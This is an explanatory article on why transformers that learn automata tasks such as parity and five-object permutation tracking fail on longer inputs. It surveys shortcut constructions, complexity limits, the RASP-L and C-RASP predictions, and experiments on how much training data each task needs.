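# Why Transformers That Learn Automata Fail on Longer Inputs, and What Has Been Tried

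## Automata, shortcuts and what it means to work on longer inputs

Researchers often test transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, on small artificial problems in which a simple rule fixes the right answer, because they can then check every output and study how the network arrived at it. Some of these problems come from automata theory, the study of machines with limited memory. The network receives a sequence of symbols, each of which may change the machine's state, and has to output the state after every symbol or at the end. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can learn many of these tasks almost without error at the lengths it was trained on and then fail on longer sequences. The usual explanation is that it has learned a shortcut, a parallel computation that replaces the step-by-step update and depends on quantities that covered only a limited range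 in training.

### Semiautomata, with two examples

A semiautomaton has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. From a starting state q_0 and inputs σ_1, …, σ_T it produces the states

q_t = δ(q_{t-1}, σ_t), for t = 1, …, T.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines simulating a semiautomaton as outputting this sequence of states correctly for every possible input. Most of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

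Parity, the smallest interesting case, is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It needs two states, 0 for even and 1 for odd. An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged and an input of 1 flips it. Starting from state 0, the string 1011 gives the states 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the number of ones is odd. Each bit is one operation, and the length of a problem is its number of operations, which is four in this example.

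The second example has many more states. Five objects start in the order ABCDE, and each operation swaps the objects in two places. Swapping the first and second places gives BACDE. Swapping the second and third places then gives BCADE, and swapping the first and fifth gives ECADB. The state is the current order, so there are 5! = 120 states. This task is called permutation composition, and S5 is the group of all rearrangements of five objects. Parity depends only on how many ones the input contains, but here the order of the inputs matters. Doing the first two swaps in reverse order gives CABDE instead of BCADE.

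Many other problems reduce to tracking letters as they are moved around. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) cite a 1986 result by the computer scientist David Barrington that simulating finite automata and evaluating Boolean expressions can be translated into tracking permutations of five or more objects. They leave open whether language models use the same mechanism for situations described in ordinary prose.

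A recurrent neural network solves both examples by updating a vector of numbers, the hidden state, with each input. It computes the new state from the old one and the next input, h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t), using the same function g every time. It applies g four times for 1011 and three times for the three swaps. If g reproduces δ exactly, the network is correct on inputs of any length, because the computation at each step doesn't depend on how many steps came before. However, the steps must run one after another, so T operations take T steps.

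### What a transformer does in one pass

A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector and passes all the vectors together through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The network computes the weights from the vectors, and they are nonnegative and sum to one. Attention nearly copies one position's vector when almost all the weight falls there, and it takes a plain mean when the weight is spread evenly. The second part, a small feedforward network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), applies the same function to each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

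An average ignores the order of the things averaged, so transformers need a positional encoding, a signal that marks the position of each token (one item of the input) in the sequence. The classic form adds the values of sine and cosine waves at that position to each token's vector. A linear encoding is simpler and uses a number proportional to the position. With either encoding, a model trained on sequences of 40 tokens has never processed the encoding of position 41. Liu and colleagues note that a model without a positional encoding still gets some information about position, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

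Layers run one after another, each with its own weights, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the network can perform. A longer input adds positions but no layers. A transformer would need about as many layers as operations to imitate the recurrent network, with layer t computing q_t from q_{t-1}. (A looped transformer avoids this limit because it applies the same block of layers repeatedly and can do so more times for longer inputs.) A 16-layer model that correctly tracks 100 swaps must therefore do something other than one update per layer.

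### Shortcuts

Liu and colleagues call a sequence of networks f_1, f_2, f_3, … a shortcut if, for every length T, f_T simulates the semiautomaton at length T and the depth of f_T is o(T), which means that depth divided by T tends to zero as T grows. Constant depth and depth that grows with the logarithm of T both qualify, but a depth of T/2 does not.

The definition includes some uninteresting cases, such as a constant-depth network wide enough to store the answer to every input. For parity on 100 bits, that network would need 2^100 entries, about 10^30. The shortcuts worth studying have a width that grows at most polynomially in T, and two kinds of these matter most.

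A single layer can compute parity by counting the ones and reducing the count modulo 2. Attention spreads its weight evenly over the bits, which gives the share of ones; on 1011 that is 3/4. Correcting for the number of positions gives the count, 3, and the MLP maps it to its remainder modulo 2, which is 1. The layer never computes an intermediate parity. As a function of the count, the MLP's output is a line with a limited number of bends, but the remainder switches between 0 and 1 each time the count increases by one. The construction by Liu and colleagues therefore uses the MLP as a lookup table, with four units for each possible count, so its width grows in proportion to the input length T.

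**Composing in pairs.** Swaps need a different method because a count loses their order. The network stores rearrangements and produces a state only at the end. Combining rearrangements is associative, so the network can combine the first two operations, combine the next two, and then combine the results to get the same effect as doing all four in order. In the three-swap example, the first layer combines the first two swaps into the rearrangement that takes ABCDE to BCADE, and the second layer combines that with the third swap. Each position holds the joint effect of the last two operations after layer 1, the last four after layer 2, and the last eight after layer 3. This method therefore uses log₂ T layers for T operations, rounded up, which is 7 layers for 100 operations and 10 for 1,000.

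The pairwise method works for every semiautomaton, and the width it needs depends on the number of states, not the input length. It also resembles what some trained models do. Li and colleagues trained or fine-tuned language models on permutation composition and found patterns consistent with pairwise composition, but no evidence of step-by-step simulation. In some models, the pairwise pattern followed a stage that computed only whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

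### A limit on constant depth

Parity has a constant-depth shortcut, and so does tracking three objects, which reduces to two modular counts. Nobody has found one for tracking five objects, and there is good reason to think none exists. Liu and colleagues show that no transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and a precision that grows only as the logarithm of the input length can simulate S5, the five-object case, at all lengths unless TC0 = NC1. TC0 and NC1 are classes of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. TC0 circuits have constant depth and gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs, while the depth of NC1 circuits grows as the logarithm of the input length (*M²RNN*, 2026). Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1.

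Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes strong lower bounds against TC0 circuits as a central open problem, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) still makes the S5 limit conditional on this conjecture. If the conjecture holds, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log T, so the pairwise method is about as shallow as any solution can be.

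This limit concerns what happens as T grows without bound, so it does not rule out a network with enough layers to handle 100 swaps. It also does not explain why transformers that learn parity fail on longer strings, because parity is in TC0.

### Longer inputs and different inputs

Length generalization means staying accurate on problems longer than any in training. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) calls it a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying pattern. It also matters in practice because long training sequences are rare and expensive. Training on more data of the same kind often doesn't solve the problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) summarizes growing evidence that in many cases neither model size nor the number of training examples is the deciding factor.

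A shift in input statistics changes the make-up of the inputs but not their length. Suppose the training strings are 40 fair coin flips. A typical string then has about 20 ones, and fewer than one in a thousand has under 10 or over 30. If 90% of the bits in the test strings are ones, the typical count is 36. The semiautomaton is the same, and the shift would not affect a step-by-step solution, but a model that counts first now has to handle counts that almost never occurred at the end of a training string.

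Longer inputs usually bring several such changes at once. With fair bits, a string of length 128 has about 64 ones, more than any training string of length 40 could hold, and its positions past 40 lie outside the trained range. Each additional 1 changes the average by 1/128 instead of 1/40, so the MLP has to distinguish values that are closer together. Permutation composition also requires more layers as the input grows. A drop in accuracy alone is therefore not enough to identify which of these changes caused it.

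### How to read the accuracy figures

Chance accuracy differs between tasks. Guessing gets 50% on parity, so a parity model at 55% has learned almost nothing. Guessing the full order of five objects succeeds 1 time in 120, or 0.8%, so 55% on that task would be far above chance. Knowing whether the number of swaps was odd or even rules out half the possible orders and raises chance to 1 in 60.

Reported accuracy depends just as much on what counts as one correct answer. Exact-match accuracy is the share of examples in which every part of the output is right, while per-item accuracy gives credit for each part. If a model outputs BCADE where the answer is BACDE, three of the five objects are in the right place, so it scores 60% per item and zero by exact match. Results for whole state sequences have the same ambiguity. A parity model that is perfect on the first half of each string and guesses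 on the second half scores 75% averaged over positions, 50% on the final state, and close to zero if the whole sequence must be right. Liu and colleagues average over positions. They also mostly report the best of 20 training runs, and the typical run can be much worse. Their eight-layer parity model reached 99.7% in the best run and 84.9% in the median one.

The third thing to check is the range of training lengths. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), for example, trains some models on strings of up to 50 symbols and others on strings of up to 256, and sets the test lengths relative to each model's own range. A string of 200 symbols is longer than any the first group saw in training but within the second group's range.

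Length generalization concerns inputs longer than those seen in training, so failure inside the training range is a separate problem. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that a two-layer transformer trained on S5 problems of 1 to 16 operations solved them only up to length 6 and was at chance from length 12. That model was too shallow even for its training set. By contrast, Li and colleagues trained on sequences of 100 operations and found perfect accuracy up to roughly that length, followed by a steep drop.

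### Exact at one length, different at the next

The definition of a shortcut uses a separate network for each length, and f_40 and f_80 need not have anything in common. Similarly, in circuit theory, a proof that a problem lies in TC0 may use an unrelated circuit for every input size. In the counting network above, the lookup table for length 40 ends at 40. In the pairwise network, each position has to read from the position 1, 2, 4 or 8 places back, which the construction by Liu and colleagues finds using an angle on a circle. The size of that angle depends on T. Doubling T changes the angles and also adds a layer. Both methods exist at every length, but the weights that give exact answers at one length differ from those for the next.

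Different solutions can also fit the training data equally well. Suppose a network outputs the correct parity when a string has at most 40 ones, and outputs 0 otherwise. It is correct on every string of at most 40 bits, so no amount of training data of that length would reveal the flaw. It is wrong on a string of 41 ones, and on long strings with many ones it is right about half the time, which is chance.

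*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measures, at each input length, what share of a bounded range of weight settings solves the task exactly. For parity, in the small transformers it analyzes, that share is zero once the length exceeds the network's width by more than one. No choice of weights keeps such a network exact as the strings grow, although it can be exact on short ones.

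*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that, for certain restricted transformers, an exact fit to all data up to some length guarantees the right function at every length. The argument relies on automata with an ordered structure, which never return to a state after leaving it. The parity automaton keeps switching between its two states, so it does not have this structure.

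## Parity models that count the ones

Parity has two states and four transition rules. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on it, using networks modelled on OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 but tiny by current standards. The transformers learned parity almost perfectly but failed when the test strings contained a different share of ones than the training strings. The experiments link this failure to the number of ones read so far.

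### Nineteen tasks at length 100

The paper covers 19 semiautomata. Seven are counters that add their inputs modulo a number from 2 to 8, and parity is the counter modulo 2. Two run several parity counters side by side. Another seven involve operations whose order matters, including rearranging four or five objects. The last three are a checker for nested brackets and two versions of a walk along a line, where a step into the wall at either end has no effect.

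For each task, the researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers, vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads per layer, each of which computes its own attention average. Every training step used new random strings of 100 symbols. A run used between 600,000 and 5 million strings, depending on the task. There are about 10^30 bit strings of length 100, so memorizing the answers to whole strings would not have helped. The models were trained to predict the state after every symbol, so each string supplied 100 labels.

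For every task, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy at some depth on new strings of the same length. The median run was often far less accurate. The table gives accuracy as the percentage of positions at which the model output the right state.

| Layers | Parity, best run | Parity, median run | Five objects, best run | Five objects, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8 | 83.0 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
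| 4 | 100 | 80.9 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| 12 | 100 | 86.4 | 97.2 | 91.3 |
| 16 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.1 |

The low figures for five objects are less impressive than a comparison with the 0.8% expected from guessing suggests, because a model that got the first 11 states right and guessed the other 89 would score about 11.7%.

Extra layers did not always help. On the task with three parity counters side by side, the best 10-layer run reached 100%, but the best 16-layer run reached only 80.6%. The depth needed in practice also didn't follow the theory closely. Models needed 10 layers to pass 99% when tracking the even rearrangements of four objects but only seven for five objects, even though the four-object task is a special case of the five-object one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger task may be easier to learn because its labels carry more information.

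Accuracy in individual runs could fall after rising, and it depended heavily on the random starting weights. Averaging the weights over recent training steps generally helped, while dropout (switching off random units during training) helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Training also worked on most tasks at lengths above 100, but it became too unstable and compute-intensive to continue. The researchers reported the best run because they wanted to know whether ordinary training can find a shortcut at all.

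### How one layer counts

The counting shortcut for parity starts from the average of the bits so far. That average is 3/4 for both 1011, which has three ones, and 10111011, which has six. Since the average alone can't determine the parity, the network also needs some signal for how many bits it has read.

Liu and colleagues handle this in their construction with a padding token at the start of the string. For strings of length T, attention at position t gives each of the t bits a raw weight of 1 and gives the padding token a raw weight of 2T − t. These add up to 2T at every position, so each bit's normalized weight is always 1/(2T). With T = 40, the output is 3/80 after 1011 and 6/80 after 10111011. The positional encoding supplies log(2T − t), because attention exponentiates its scores before normalizing them.

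The MLP then has to map 0/80, 1/80, 2/80, 3/80 to 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. Its units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so each unit adds one bend to a function made of straight pieces. Four units can make a bump that equals 1 close to one chosen value and 0 at the other possible values. The construction makes one bump for each possible count and multiplies it by the correct output for that count. That takes 164 units for the 41 possible counts at length 40 and 404 units at length 100. Both would fit in the trained models' 512-unit MLPs.

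The table stores the outputs for 37 ones and 39 ones separately instead of computing both with a formula such as "the remainder after division by 2", so the model can't learn the entry for 39 from a training set without any string of 39 ones. Liu and colleagues point out that this could explain some of the few mistakes at the training length, since a rare count may turn up in the test strings. The constructed table has no entries for counts above 40 and outputs 0 for all of them. The position signal also fails at position 80, where the padding token would need a raw weight of zero, which no finite attention score can produce.

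In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) prove that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For parity this equals the length of the string, because every flip changes the answer, but for a one-layer transformer it grows more slowly. The one-layer counter doesn't contradict this result because it depends on T, with a different, wider network at each length. Kozachinskiy and Steifer also build a transformer for parity whose positional encoding doesn't depend on the length, so parity doesn't require a length-specific encoding. Their construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

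### Units that repeat

Liu and colleagues note that the MLP would not need the table if some of its units had a periodic activation function, such as a sine. One such unit is enough for parity. If c is the count, sin(πc + π/2) is 1 when c is even and −1 when c is odd, whether c is 3 or 4,001.

In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) studied this idea in two-layer MLPs without attention. The task is to add m numbers modulo p, which is parity when p = 2. The network receives the number of times each value occurs, so it does not have to count. They prove that a sine network with two units and bias terms (constants added before the activation) can compute the sum exactly at all lengths. A ReLU network without bias terms needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) units, which for parity means 10 at 40 bits and 32 at 128 bits. In their experiments, the sine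 networks stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths, while the ReLU networks fell to chance.

They also prove, again assuming no bias terms, that no ReLU network can be exact at two lengths that leave different remainders modulo p, such as 40 and 41 bits for parity. Without bias terms, multiplying all the counts by the same factor doesn't change the prediction. The counts for a string of 40 ones and a string of 41 ones differ only by such a factor, but the strings have opposite parities, so the network must get one of them wrong. The theorem doesn't cover GPT-2's MLPs, which have bias terms that the lookup table above relies on.

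A sine unit would also solve only part of the problem in a transformer. The MLP receives an average instead of a count, and the factor that converts the average into a count depends on how many bits came before. Huang and Li also tested sine units in transformers, but the advantage they report there is that the models need fewer training examples.

### Strings with a different share of ones

To see whether trained models depend on the count, Liu and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on strings of 40 fair bits, again with a label at every position. (The main text describes these as the models from the length-100 experiments, but the appendix gives 40 as the training length.) They then tested the models on 40-bit strings, varying the probability of a one from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from 0.5. An LSTM,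 a type of recurrent network, trained for comparison with one layer and 128 hidden units, had perfect accuracy at every probability.

These strings contain far more ones than the training strings usually do. In a training string of 100 fair bits, the number of ones has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and it exceeds 65 about once in a thousand strings. The mean rises to 90 if 90% of the bits are ones, and to 100 if the string is lengthened to 200 fair bits.

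At the training length of 40, raising the probability of a one to 0.9 moves the average count of ones from 20 to 36. About one in 11 million fair 40-bit strings has 36 or more ones, and the paper's longest runs used only 5 million strings, so a lookup table would have to produce answers for counts that had probably never occurred at the end of a training string.

Labels at every position train the model on a wider range of counts, because each 40-bit string also provides its prefixes of 1 to 39 bits as examples. A total of five ones is rare after 40 bits but typical after 10, so the model sees plenty of examples of it. However, these labels add no counts higher than the final totals, and they tie each count to a certain range of positions.

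A string of all ones can distinguish a model that looks up the count alone from one that looks up the count together with the position. One fair string in 1,024 starts with ten ones, so a training run contains hundreds or thousands of examples. One in a million starts with 20 ones, which gives a handful of examples at best, and one in a billion starts with 30. A model that looks up the count alone should do well until roughly the 30th bit, because counts up to 30 are common enough at later positions. A model that also uses the position should start making errors around the 20th bit. The early positions are easy for both, which raises the accuracy averaged over all positions.

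Liu and colleagues also tested this dependence directly by grouping test strings by their number of ones, which they placed at random positions. Accuracy declined as the number of ones moved away from its expected value in training, as the counting hypothesis predicts. But the models did worse on strings with few ones than on strings with many. A model using a table indexed by the count alone should do worse on strings with many ones, since small counts occur in every training string and very large counts almost never do.

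The proposed explanation is that the models learned to associate count with position. In training, a small count usually occurs early in the string, but in a test string with five ones the count is still small at the end. Models trained with randomly shifted positions did much better on small counts, which supports this explanation. However, it does not show why errors at small counts should outnumber errors at large ones. With fair bits, 5 ones among 40 are exactly as rare as 35, and the same symmetry holds at every earlier position. The combinations of count and position in the training data are therefore equally sparse for small and large counts, so the asymmetry in errors must come from something else in how the networks learned the task.

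### Strings of up to 128 bits

For the length test, Liu and colleagues kept the bits fair, trained on strings of 40 bits, and tested on lengths from 8 to 128 in steps of 8. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length, while the LSTM again made no errors. If unfamiliar counts were the only difficulty, lengths just past 40 should be fairly easy, and accuracy should fall somewhere between 50 and 80. A fair string of 50 bits has about 25 ones, well inside the training range, and one of 80 bits has about 40, the most that any training string could contain. But every position past 40 is also new to the model, which could cause errors straight away.

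The researchers separated the two causes by changing the positions in training. For each batch of strings, they added a random whole number between 0 and 400 to all the position indices, so that training covered every position in the test. The models improved greatly on long strings but were still not perfect. Removing the positional encoding had a similar effect. In principle, parity does not require positional encoding, because the answer does not depend on the order of the bits.

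Unfamiliar positions therefore explain much of the failure, but some of it remains even when the positions are familiar. Unfamiliar counts are a natural candidate for the rest, because a 40-bit string has at most 40 ones however its position indices are shifted. The experiment does not rule out other causes, such as attention having to average over more tokens.

Transformers also failed on longer strings of nested brackets, in a test with two kinds of bracket and a nesting depth of at most four. Shifting the positions and removing the positional encoding each helped, as they did for parity. Unlike in parity, the order of the symbols matters here, and Liu and colleagues write that they understand less clearly why removing the encoding helps. Only one of their remedies eliminated the failure on long strings completely. It had the model write out each state before computing the next, and it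 biased attention toward recent tokens.

### Correct shortcuts that training covers only in part

Shortcuts in the sense of Liu and colleagues are valid ways to compute the answer. For example, a counting network with a complete table gets every 40-bit string right. In most of machine learning, a shortcut is instead a misleading feature that happens to work on the training data, as when an image classifier recognizes cows by the grass behind them.

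They connect the two meanings of "shortcut" by arguing that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". A parallel computation can introduce an intermediate variable that the automaton does not have, such as the count of ones. The network's accuracy then depends on how well the training data covered that variable's values, even if the data thoroughly covered the automaton's states and transitions.

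A step-by-step parity solution needs four rules, one for each combination of state and input bit. A random string of 40 fair bits almost always contains all four many times, and a longer string adds no new ones. A model that counts the ones needs a table with 41 entries for 40 bits, one for each count from 0 to 40. If the answer also depends on the position, there are 860 possible combinations of position and count, and those with far more zeros than ones, or the reverse, almost never occur in training. For 128 bits, there are 8,384 combinations.

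This argument applies less to a shortcut that combines the bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs. The intermediate value for each block is its parity, which is always 0 or 1, so changing the share of ones creates no new values. Liu and colleagues mention this construction as a possible starting point for shortcuts that withstand a change in the input statistics. It would still need more layers for longer strings.

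### How strong the evidence for counting is

Eight layers were enough for either method. Combining 40 bits in pairs takes six, so depth did not force the models to count. The test with a changed share of ones is therefore the most informative of the experiments. A model that had learned an exact step-by-step or pairwise solution would have passed it, because the length, positions and intermediate values all stay within the training range. The errors suggest that the models relied on some quantity that varies with the number of ones. This could be the total count, but counts over parts of the string, or the difference between the number of ones and zeros, could fail in much the same way.

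Liu and colleagues present counting as a possible explanation. They do not claim to have reverse-engineered the models or that the trained networks match their mathematical constructions. The attention patterns they show come from the walk along a line with nine cells. One head in the first layer spread its weight evenly over the earlier positions, as a head computing a running sum would. Heads in the fourth layer focused on the positions where the walker was at a wall, after which the earlier moves no longer matter. These patterns agree with the paper's construction for that task. They make evenly spread attention plausible in the parity models too, but they do not show what those models' MLPs do with the average.

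Li and colleagues used stronger methods on the related problem of tracking rearranged objects. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a chosen quantity from the network's hidden vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present but does not show that the network uses it. So they also used activation patching, which copies hidden vectors from the computation on one input into the computation on another and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

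Some of their models, but not all, have an early odd-or-even stage. This stage solves a parity problem, which a parallel computation can do in a fixed number of layers. Which method a model learned was highly random, although the researchers could steer it by training on a different task first. They probed for the parity and not for a running count, so the probes do not show how the early stage computes the parity.

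The 2022 curves of Liu and colleagues average 25 runs. If parity models vary as much from run to run as the models of Li and colleagues, the average could mix networks that count with networks that do something else. That might help explain why the errors at small and large counts do not follow one simple pattern.

Probing and patching could directly test whether a transformer trained on parity counts the ones. A probe would have to recover the number of ones from the hidden vectors more accurately than parity alone would allow. The researcher would then replace the hidden vector with one from a string that has one more 1 and check whether the output flips. Repeating this with counts of 36 or more would show whether the errors begin where the training data end. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, so their evidence for counting comes mainly from which strings the models get wrong.

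## Which tasks a fixed-depth transformer carries over to longer inputs

Transformers handle longer inputs much better on some tasks than on parity. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained models to name the most common symbol in strings of up to 10 symbols. The median model was right on half of the 60-symbol strings, while guessing among the 52 possible symbols would be right only about 2% of the time. On parity, their models did no better than chance once the test strings were five bits longer than the training strings. Several research groups have tried to predict such differences from the task itself, before training a model on it.

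### Tasks with a short program

Zhou and colleagues base their prediction on RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, a 2021 programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Some operations apply a function at each position separately, as the MLP does. Another lets each position pick out the earlier positions that meet a condition and average their values, as attention does. A program is a fixed list of operations without loops or branches, and each takes at most one layer, so a longer input doesn't need more layers.

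RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. All values are small integers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't halve a position or add two positions. RASP-L excludes this index arithmetic because position vectors that support it on 20 tokens may not support it on 50.

The conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to work on longer inputs if the task has a short RASP-L program and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that give wrong answers on other inputs. It is based on a simple model of learning in which transformers tend to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set.

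Counting from one number to another has such a program. Given 2 and 5, the model should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. The program finds the two numbers in the prompt and keeps adding one to its latest output until it reaches the second number. Models whose longest training sequences had at least 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150. When all training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize at all, which fits the requirement for varied data.

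Copying a string has a short program if no token repeats. To continue the copy of a c d b after writing a c, the model finds the earlier c and outputs the token that followed it. Models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. This method fails for strings made of only two different tokens, because the latest token occurs in many places. The model then has to work out which position it has reached, which requires index arithmetic. As the conjecture predicts, models trained on such strings failed on longer ones.

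Parity has no known RASP-L program. Updating the state bit by bit would require a loop. Counting the ones and taking the remainder would require a sum that works for numbers larger than any in training, and Zhou and colleagues do not expect a transformer to learn one. They filled the context with several examples and shifted it randomly, which trained every position. Unfamiliar positions therefore can't explain the failure on longer inputs. Liu and colleagues saw large gains on parity from shifting positions, but they averaged accuracy over positions, so the two results are hard to compare.

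The idea also led to a correct prediction when training and test strings had the same length. The task was to decide whether all 20 bits of a string were ones, and in the training strings the last five bits were always ones. A function that ignores those five bits fits the training data and is simpler by one common measure, the degree of the polynomial that computes it. The one-line RASP-L program instead searches the whole string for a zero. The trained transformer was right on every test string, including those whose only zero was among the last five bits.

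The conjecture has limits, most of which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Finding the shortest program for a training set is probably intractable, and failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists. The conjecture also can't predict how far a model will generalize. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* adds repetition to RASP-L, which makes it possible to write a program for parity. Zhou and colleagues also use RASP-L to judge which scratchpads should help.

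*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task with a short program may still be hard to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations at once and may not settle on that program. The paper also predicts that some ordinary transformers will learn parity, because a first layer that mostly ignores positions already averages the input bits. Averaging is the first step of the counting shortcut, so such a model could learn parity at its training lengths and still fail on longer inputs.

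### A theorem about an idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized form of training. For each maximum length n, the procedure chooses a transformer with almost the lowest penalty among those that give exactly the right outputs on every input up to length n/2. The penalty grows with the number of layers and attention heads, the size and precision of the weights, and the attention between distant positions that depends on position alone, but it doesn't depend on the network's width.

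The theorem covers tasks that a single computation with a fixed number of layers can solve at every length. This computation may use positions only for looking back a fixed distance and for following a repeating pattern, such as whether a position is odd or even. For any such task, once the training inputs are long enough, every transformer the procedure chooses is correct on all inputs up to twice the training length.

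The proof works by elimination. If the penalty stays bounded, the chosen transformers can implement only finitely many different algorithms, even as their width grows. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some input length and is ruled out once the training inputs reach that length. Only correct algorithms remain once the training inputs are long enough, but the theorem doesn't give that length.

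Unlike the theorem's setting, real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs, and gradient descent may not find the solution with the lowest penalty. The theorem also assumes that attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the input length, which standard transformers don't do. This scaling helps attention stay focused as the number of positions grows. For tasks outside the class, the theorem does not rule out success at twice the training length, but a separate result shows that generalization fails if the test inputs are long enough relative to the training inputs.

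To show that a task belongs to the class, Huang and colleagues write a program for it in C-RASP, another language of this family. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and it can add, subtract and compare counts, but it has no operation for taking their remainders. For example, it can decide whether a string has more ones than zeros by comparing two counts. It can check nested brackets of one kind by testing that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals match at the end.

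Parity has no C-RASP program. For programs that don't use positions, strings made only of ones show why. Once such a string is long enough, each count in the program either stops growing or grows by one with every further symbol. Any comparison between sums of these counts then eventually settles on one result, so the program gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings. The correct answer to parity changes with every added one, so the program can't compute it.

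Access to positions doesn't help a C-RASP program compute parity if the 1s are evenly spaced. Suppose the gap between 1s is longer than any distance the program looks back, and is a multiple of the period of every repeating pattern it uses. The surroundings of every 1 then look the same to the program, so it would again have to tell an even number of 1s from an odd number using counts alone. This result applies only to C-RASP programs, so it does not contradict the parity transformer that Kozachinskiy and Steifer constructed.

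A small change to a task can determine whether it has a C-RASP program. Deciding whether a string of identical symbols has even length also takes a two-state automaton that changes state at every symbol, but this task has a C-RASP program. The number of state changes equals the position, so the program only needs to check whether the last position is even.

A third two-state task has no C-RASP program. The task is to track a switch that the symbol b turns on, a turns off, and e leaves alone. A program would have to find the last symbol that wasn't e, however far back it is. Looking back a fixed distance can miss that symbol, and counting the earlier a's and b's doesn't show which came last. Huang and colleagues prove that no program exists by reducing the question to a known result in logic.

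An argument about information shows that copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers are also outside the class. When an input of 2N symbols is split in half, tasks in the class need only about log N bits about the first half to do all the computations on the second half. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires all N symbols of the first half, which is far more than log N bits.

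*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as a central tool for studying length generalization and uses an extension of it that can compare symbols without memorizing each one. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) derives similar guarantees for the extended language, but they still assume idealized learning.

### How the predictions did in experiments

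Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. They shifted the inputs randomly so that training covered all the positions. The tests included 17 languages that finite automata can recognize and eight algorithmic problems, among them parity, addition and both kinds of copying. On the languages, an answer counted as correct only if the output was right at every step of the string.

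Thirteen of the 17 languages have a C-RASP program, and the other four provably have none. The models generalized to longer inputs on those 13 but not on the other four. Where a program needed no positional information, models without positional encodings also generalized. The results on the algorithmic problems matched the predictions too.

This is a strong record, but the search for network settings favored success. The researchers tried settings in order of increasing complexity until one did well on inputs of up to almost 100 symbols, then tested on lengths 101 to 150. A success therefore shows that some setting generalizes, not that a typical training run would. The failures are more striking because even this search didn't find a setting that avoided them.

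### How much data each length costs

Most studies of these failures test models on inputs longer than those in training. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how much data a model needs to learn the lengths it is trained on. The main task, adding a sequence of numbers modulo m, has m states and is the same as parity when m = 2.

The researchers compared three kinds of supervision. With final-answer supervision, the model learns only from the last state. In the scratchpad format, it reads the whole input and then writes out every partial sum. In the third format, it outputs the current state at each input symbol, as the models of Liu and colleagues did. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The search took more than 200,000 runs. The transformer had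 six layers, and the LSTM had one.

The table shows the number of training strings needed for parity when the lengths ranged evenly from two bits up to a maximum.

| Model | Supervision | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 bits | Up to 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final answer | 37 | 549 | not learned |
| Transformer | Scratchpad | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| Transformer | State at every bit | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
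| LSTM | Final answer | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| LSTM | Scratchpad | 45 | 692 | 13,400 |
| LSTM | State at every bit | 4 | 4 | 2 |

When trained only on final answers, the transformer needed more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings to learn the task up to 10 bits. It didn't learn the task up to 20 bits even when it could train on almost all of the roughly 2.1 million possible strings, so it failed even within the training lengths. The LSTM learned from as few as two strings when it was given the state at every bit, although this is the best of 15 runs and each string provides many labels.

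The number of strings the transformer needed also grew quickly with the number of states. For sequences of up to 20 numbers, with the state labelled at every step, it needed about 2,000 strings for modulus 2, 66,800 for modulus 3 and 2 million for modulus 5, while the LSTM needed 2, 6 and 80.

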